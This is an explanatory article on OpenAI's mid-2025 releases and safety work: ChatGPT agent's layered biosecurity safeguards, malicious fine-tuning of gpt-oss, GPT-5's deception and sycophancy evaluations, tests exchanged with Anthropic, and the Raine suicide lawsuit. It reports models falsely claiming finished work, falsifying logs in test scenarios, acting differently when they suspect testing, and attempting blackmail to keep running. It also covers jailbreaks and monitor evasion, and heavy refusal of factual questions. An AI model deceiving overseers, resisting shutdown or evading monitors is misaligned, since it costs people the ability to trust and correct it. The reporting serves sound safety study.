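# OpenAI from July to September 2025: GPT-5, gpt-oss and the Raine lawsuit

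## July to 5 August: ChatGPT agent and the open-weight gpt-oss models

OpenAI, an American company controlled by a nonprofit in mid-2025, develops large AI models. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users that spring and ran on a model named GPT-4o by default. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April after widespread complaints, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the company's focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

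The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what safeguards a release needs. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, published at release.

### ChatGPT agent and the High classification

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a mode in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. The agent could navigate websites, run code, read a user's email if the user connected it, and produce spreadsheets and slides. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before making a purchase or taking any other step with real consequences, and to refuse bank transfers.

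In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model ignored such instructions in 95% of one set of browser tests. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent, resisted 75% in the version built on the reasoning model o3. These figures are for the model alone, without the agent's monitors and confirmation requests.

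ChatGPT agent's biological classification drew more attention. The agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, and GPT-5 followed in August. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the policy defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

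OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met this definition. It reasoned that earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that, although each new gain looked minor by itself, enough of them would bring some model to High.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that examines biological risk, found that the agent performed about as well as o3 overall, but better on tasks that involve gathering and comparing many sources. On ten very hard literature questions, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed, which biases the comparison against o3. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's other models but scored below the median expert's 42%. Seven outside experts tried a version without refusals and rated it close to a specialist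 on knowledge tasks. They expected graduate students with laboratory experience to gain the most. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, disputed a common argument among sceptics of biological risk, that models only repeat what a search engine would find. He said this "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was, as quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (Nolan, 2025). He conceded that OpenAI could not say for sure whether the agent would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but called a release without safeguards "deeply irresponsible".

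### The safeguards, layer by layer

As late as April, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. After the classification, the company no longer relied on such limitations for ChatGPT agent, because the model might help a novice build a weapon. The case for releasing it depended instead on how well its safeguards worked.

OpenAI first trained the agent to refuse every request for help with weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or an attack. It then tested the agent on difficult prompts from red-teamers (people a developer asks to attack its system), who all had PhDs relevant to biosafety. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of these prompts and to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts that resembled real traffic.

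OpenAI monitored the model's conversations with a topic classifier, a fast program that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. It caught 96% of biology content (a recall of 0.960). About a quarter of what it flagged was not biology, but these false positives do little harm because a flag only sends the conversation on for a closer look.

That closer look came from a reasoning monitor, a slower model that checks whether an answer falls into a forbidden category and can block it. Its recall was 0.838 on a test set that OpenAI had deliberately made hard. Roughly a third of what it flagged there was harmless, but OpenAI accepted these false positives so that the monitor would miss fewer forbidden answers.

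Account bans were the last layer. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users who kept probing for dangerous material, and OpenAI could ban them or, in extreme cases, tell the police. This layer relied on the assumption in OpenAI's threat model that an attacker would need weeks or months of questioning, long enough for someone to notice. In a trial on two days of red-team traffic, the process identified every active tester, and staff banned their accounts.

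A worked example shows how the figures combine. Take 1,000 of the expert red-team prompts. Training fails on 121 of them. The classifier passes about 116 of those unsafe answers to the monitor, and the monitor stops about 97. Some 24 reach the user, or 2.4%:

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the three rates on different sets: expert attacks for the model, a sample representing everyday traffic for the classifier, and a collection of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version for the monitor. (A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model give answers it was trained to withhold.) The monitor would presumably catch more on easier material. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, which may well be wrong. A prompt that gets past the model by disguising its purpose could get past the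 monitor in the same way. If the failures overlapped completely, all 121 unsafe answers would get through.

The rate per prompt also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of producing an unsafe answer, someone who sent fifty such prompts would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one. One answer is far from enough to make a weapon, given how long OpenAI says the work takes, but the risk from repeated attempts makes it important to catch the attacker's account early.

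### What testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards over four rounds. It found seven universal jailbreaks, each a single strategy that works across many dangerous questions, and OpenAI patched all seven. Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. It began its work on o3 and an older set of defences, and OpenAI later reproduced the attacks in early versions of the agent. The number of jailbreaks therefore does not measure how hard the released product was to break. OpenAI promised the institute the updated system for further tests, but the card reports no results from them.

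FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some layers of the defences but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

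OpenAI also had novices with no biosafety training take two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions on creating a biological threat. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and search engines and the agent, with its safeguards on, for the other. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

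OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, a Cohen's d of 0.6, which means a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. The results are evidence against an effect above that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one. For the first topic, the published margins of error imply a difference anywhere from about 3 points worse to 15 points better with the agent. When OpenAI argued that harmful information was unlikely to leak out in small pieces, it nonetheless cited the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is more than a study of this size can support. Because the safeguards were on, the scores also cannot settle Barak's dispute with the sceptics about what the model could do without them.

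Outside opinion was fairly positive. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presented the release as a model for other developers and praised OpenAI's early precautions and outside testing. She left open how well the defences would withstand jailbreaks in practice and how quickly OpenAI would catch a real attacker. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, in the newsletter Transformer, credited the British institute with what may have been the first direct contribution by a government body to making a model safer. The article also raised concerns about other developers, because little in the law required them to take precautions or publish safety information. OpenAI had taken precautions by choice, while its rival xAI had just released Grok 4 with no published safety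 information.

### gpt-oss and malicious fine-tuning

On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models. Anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. The classifier, the monitor and the bans all depend on OpenAI running the model, so they do not apply to copies that other people run, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

The two gpt-oss models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The company had postponed the release in July because, Transformer reported, it wanted "time to run additional safety tests and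 review high-risk areas".

The Preparedness Framework calls for tests that match the access an attacker will have, including further training if OpenAI releases the weights. A team at the company therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who has machine-learning skill, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own training system to simulate the attack.

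In one part of the training, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model exceeded the expert baseline. Refusal training therefore offers little protection once a model's weights are public.

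The team also trained two versions of gpt-oss to be more capable, one in biology, using specialist material and practice in web browsing, and one in hacking, using exercises from security competitions. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. In cybersecurity, o3 did better on every test, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. The extra hacking practice helped little because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too early, which gpt-oss had already been trained at length to avoid.

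OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the Framework, concluded that even the altered model fell short of High. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model scored only a little below o3. OpenAI placed o3 below High as well, but in July it had described its earlier models as on the cusp of that level.

OpenAI also argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, mostly by small margins, but it had a clear lead on one new test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the release did not significantly advance what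 open models could do.

The team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison was uneven. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this understates the rivals' worst case. The omission helps OpenAI's conclusion, since rivals given the same treatment would probably have closed some of the gap. But it also means that nobody had measured how dangerous the models already in circulation could become, even though OpenAI's whole argument uses them as its baseline.

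### METR's review and the argument from marginal risk

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's brief was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether the release was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

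METR made 17 recommendations. It said OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's model card gives only a combined total for all three reviewers, 11 of 22. OpenAI made some substantial changes, including repairing a protocol-debugging test that had overstated performance, rerunning every model on it, and adding training data aimed at the same skill.

The recommendation that METR considers only partly met concerns the meaning of High. OpenAI has never published the scores that would put a model in that class. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them. o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that METR looked at, so a model's classification might depend on the fourth, the protocol test, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. AI Lab Watch's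 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the written definition leaves unclear whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Framework also allows for "holistic judgment". Using that judgment, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in July for an incremental gain over o3, and three weeks later decided that a model slightly weaker than o3 was not High.

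By late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Closed models had meanwhile become much more capable. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High, in its coming Astra model. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a comparable model in the first half of 2027.

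In 2025 OpenAI paired the argument from marginal risk with an absolute claim, that gpt-oss stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning. A developer releasing the weights of a model near today's frontier could hardly make that claim, but could argue from marginal risk as easily as ever, because each strong open model raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical without any single one making a clear jump, and asked developers to weigh absolute risk as well.

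In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI would struggle to meet the last condition with an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can train the safeguards away.

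## 7 to 27 August: GPT-5, the return of GPT-4o and the tests exchanged with Anthropic

On 7 August, two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was a system of several models. A router sent most messages to gpt-5-main, a fast model, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, a slower reasoning model that works through the problem in a written chain of thought before it answers.

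According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router selected a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use, including when people switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

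The router also affected safety, because the two models were not equally robust. Against known jailbreaks, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers at least six times as often as gpt-5-thinking in every category OpenAI reported, though both rates were low. Most of the card's outside tests covered only gpt-5-thinking, so they reveal little about gpt-5-main, which answered most messages.

### Safe-completions

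OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully with a request or to refuse it. That works for openly malicious requests but poorly for dual-use ones, where the model has to guess the user's intent from the wording. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with safe-completions, a method based on whether the answer is safe. The model should be as helpful as it can while keeping its answer safe.

Suppose someone asks how phishing emails fool people. A model trained on refusals might classify the person as a fraudster and decline, or as a security trainer and supply everything, including a convincing fake bank message. With safe-completions, the model would explain the usual tricks and warning signs but leave out the ready-made message. It can give both people the same answer, so it doesn't need to identify who is asking, though it still has to determine how much detail is too much.

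OpenAI tested this with 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement, who tried to plan violent attacks with gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking's answer safer in 65.1% of comparisons. OpenAI attributed this to the level of detail in the answers and to safe-completions. The raters judged safety, so their ratings don't measure how much less useful the answers were without the missing detail, although OpenAI reports that helpfulness rose substantially in its other experiments.

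The fast model handled requests for illicit advice better than GPT-4o did, but it did worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Both declines were statistically significant. OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual material as low in severity. For biology, gpt-5-thinking had the same kind of layered safeguards as ChatGPT agent.

### Sycophancy, false claims and deception

After the spring rollback, OpenAI had tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy partly by changing its standing instructions, which has a limited effect. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better.

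A model trained against a score can learn to get higher scores without becoming more candid, so measuring its answers to real users is a useful second check. In early trials, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

GPT-5 also made fewer factual errors. With web browsing on, the share of false claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. Another language model checked the claims, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time.

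OpenAI defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it has done. o3 had sometimes reported finishing tasks it had not finished. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting failure. In coding tests with an obstacle the model could not remove, gpt-5-thinking deceived in 17% of cases and o3 in 47%. When OpenAI asked about images it had deleted from the question, the rates were 9% and 87%. These tests closely resemble the training, so large gains were to be expected.

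OpenAI also ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large sample of conversations representative of everyday use. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. On a separate test set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

That precision may be lower in ordinary use. If deception is rarer there than in the test set, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either percentage, because OpenAI used the same techniques on both models.

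### Apollo, METR and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, put gpt-5-thinking through 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. The model took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo designed the scenarios to provoke deception, so these rates do not estimate how often the models deceive in ordinary use.

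The wording of the task affected the results. In one scenario that pressured the model to falsify a log, it did so in 3.4% of runs when Apollo gave it a goal such as keeping an aircraft in service, and in 20.7% when Apollo told it that the goal was its only measure of success.

METR measured how difficult a piece of work the model could complete alone. It gives an AI agent software tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success:

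p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for gpt-5-thinking, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. o3's horizon was about an hour and a half.

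METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not mean that GPT-5 could work unattended for two hours or do any two-hour job.

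The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, up from 138. In March 2026 it corrected another error in its measurements. By May the test was too easy for newer models, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead its developers strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, including one that no training had directly pushed the model to hide bad reasoning. METR also pointed out that the best time to guard against these dangers had passed before it received access, because they arise from use inside the company and from theft of the model.

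Both evaluators found evaluation awareness, meaning that the model sometimes concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it was being tested. In one METR run, it correctly named the task it was working on. In Apollo's tests, it often reasoned about what the "grader" wanted.

A test predicts ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when tested as in ordinary use. In a hypothetical example, a model suspects a test in half of its runs and deceives in 1% of those, but in 7% of the others. The evaluator would record a deception rate of 4%, while ordinary users, whose requests rarely look like tests, would face a rate closer to 7%.

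Apollo found that signs of test awareness were less common in the runs where GPT-5 acted covertly. This suggests that the model behaved better when it suspected a test, but it is only a correlation, and scenarios that look artificial may also give the model less reason to act covertly. GPT-5 often went ahead with a covert action even after considering that it might be in a test.

The chain of thought gives evaluators some protection, since they can read the suspicion there. In April 2026 OpenAI added monitoring results from 13 evaluations in 24 environments to the system card. Monitors that read the reasoning detected safety-relevant behaviour much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's, so its lower deception rate is less likely to come from better concealment. GPT-5 was also poor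 at following instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, which suggests that it would have had trouble hiding its reasoning on purpose.

Work on other systems was less reassuring. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study in which monitoring both reasoning and outputs stopped then-current models from thinking through malicious tasks undetected. In May 2026 the blog added a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitors. OpenAI's finding about length also suggests a limit of monitoring, because a monitor has less to read when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

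### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice. The router then failed for part of that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

Some users complained that the change had broken their workflows, such as prompts they had tuned to GPT-4o over months. Others wrote that they had lost a companion. On 8 August Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within days he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 15 August, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made its tone warmer and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

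Users could reasonably expect continued access to GPT-4o because they had built work around it and many were paying for it, yet OpenAI gave them no time to adapt. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI (2026) explained that subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

But users' attachment to GPT-4o may also have been a warning sign. The model scored almost three times as high as gpt-5-main for sycophancy, and some of what its users missed may have been the flattery that OpenAI was trying to remove. OpenAI had linked such behaviour to emotional over-reliance that spring. The lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed on 26 August also concerned GPT-4o.

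Both readings can be true, and they call for different remedies. Advance notice would have addressed most of the complaints about broken workflows, but it does little for people who depend on a chatbot emotionally. Restoring GPT-4o left the most attached subscribers with the more sycophantic model for another six months. Microsoft's testers found that GPT-5, too, could still improve at recognising and responding to some kinds of mental distress, a problem that OpenAI returned to in October.

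On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably hundreds of thousands of people.

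This time users had 15 days' notice. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some of them and said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) attributed the company's careful wording to the protests of the previous August and the attachment some people felt.

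### The exchange of tests with Anthropic

On 27 August OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models that summer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results mainly describe the models' own trained behaviour.

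Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of long simulated conversations with the models. It also built scenarios by hand that gave a model the chance to do harm. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, often with little persuasion.

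All the models showed some sycophancy. In the most worrying cases, a model came to endorse a simulated user's delusions, usually after some initial resistance. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Every model also attempted blackmail to keep itself running when a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control from any of these models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

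OpenAI tested whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, the rule that they should put built-in and developer instructions above a user's when they conflict. In one test, both Claude models and o3 kept a password secret every time a user tried to extract it. The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 when a user spent several turns trying to talk the model out of its instructions. They did somewhat worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on jailbreaks, but after a manual review, OpenAI attributed most of the gap on one of the two tests to the automatic grader's mistakes.

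The models differed most clearly on factual questions without web access. The Claude models refused up to 70% of them, while OpenAI's answered far more and made many more errors. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

If two models are each right on half of the questions they answer, one that refuses 70 out of 100 questions gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answers all 100 gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first model is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and otherwise the second is. The test results alone are therefore not enough to decide which policy a developer should choose.

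OpenAI and Apollo had built 13 scheming scenarios that gave a model an incentive to break a promise, sabotage a task or lie about its work, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did similarly badly. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's. When o3 planned to lie, the plan was usually explicit in its chain of thought, whereas Opus 4's reasoning was often harder to interpret. A monitor that detects scheming in one developer's model may therefore work less well on another's.

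### Why the scores do not rank the companies

Each company used tests it had built for its own purposes, which biased the results in different ways. OpenAI's staff had found many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, which may have made Claude look better. Anthropic relied on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, and much of its test software did not suit OpenAI's reasoning models. Each team also knew its own models far better than its rival's. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.

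The most persuasive results are those that went against the tester's interest. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI found the Claude models best at resisting users who tried to override their instructions. Even these findings were already becoming outdated when they were published, because GPT-5 had replaced the tested OpenAI models as ChatGPT's default three weeks earlier and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

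OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of tests in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that reporting, says the agreement would have been legally binding and neither company would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies dropped it at the contract stage.

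Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that September it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is no sign that this revived the mutual tests, though Anthropic has continued to test other developers' models on its own. The abandoned agreement covered only models already on sale, so it would not have met METR's objection that outside testing comes too late to address the risks of a developer using its own model internally.

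## 26 August to the end of September: the Raine lawsuit and ChatGPT's rules for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later talked to it about suicide. OpenAI does not dispute that those conversations happened. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. Their suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored for paying subscribers earlier that month.

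### What the parents allege

In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), the parents allege that within a few months ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and helped him plan his death.

The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, citing its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They say OpenAI knew that these features would endanger minors. They also allege that Altman rushed the model out in May 2024 to compete with Google and others, cutting safety tests short, and that staff overrode recommendations to delay.

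Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove that this decision raised OpenAI's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the complaint, the company's value rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. The increase might help show a motive, but it is not evidence that the testing was inadequate.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but never ended them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

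That autumn the parents amended their complaint to add a history of OpenAI's rules. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* says ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly instructed it instead to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". ChatGPT was still not supposed to encourage or enable self-harm, and the parents call the two instructions contradictory.

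They say OpenAI loosened the rules again on 12 February 2025, when it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". By their count, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

The timing is suggestive, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under the old rules too. Staying in the conversation is also a reasonable approach, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. OpenAI also dates the change earlier, saying it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. That is more than a year before the parents say it abandoned refusals.

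### The seven claims

Four of the seven claims allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed or that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. The parents make each allegation twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence. Under strict liability, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. For negligence, they must show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and did less than a reasonable company would have done.

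The fifth claim relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court prohibit a business practice and order a company to return money, but not award damages. The wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss. The survival action pursues the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. Besides damages, the parents want a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

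California law offers two ways to prove a design defect under strict liability. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, an argument that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) attributes to the Raines. The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. If the parents show that the design caused the harm, OpenAI must prove that the benefits were greater. The outcome of this second test would probably depend on whether OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations without making ChatGPT much less useful to everyone else.

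To prove causation, the parents must show that the defect or carelessness was more likely than not a substantial factor in Adam's death, though it need not have been the only cause. OpenAI can argue that other causes explain the death, or that suicide is an independent act for which it isn't responsible. The parents can reply that the danger was foreseeable, especially if OpenAI's own systems had detected it.

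Strict liability applies to products, so it matters whether ChatGPT is one. An earlier case had raised the same question about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's death, and the company argued that its chatbot was a service whose output was protected speech. The law firm Tyson & Mendes nonetheless described the Raine suit as apparently the first to test whether a generative AI chatbot can count as a consumer product.

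In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas expressed in it. That ruling does not bind a California state court. The distinction is also hard to apply to the Raines' case, because they object both to features such as memory and to what the chatbot wrote. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the Raines will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence.

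### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to the filing, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly sought help from people he trusted but they had ignored him. OpenAI's lawyers counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people.

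The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use (Cuthbertson, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions*). Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The evidence of earlier risk is relevant to causation but doesn't settle it, because a product can be a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already vulnerable. The number of referrals doesn't settle it either, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in another. If Adam was having 300 chats a day by April, 100 referrals over seven months is also a small number. The terms of use may help OpenAI argue that Adam shared the fault, but less so if the company could foresee that teenagers would break them.

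Outsiders cannot yet check the two accounts against the whole record. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only a portion of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

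### One case among many

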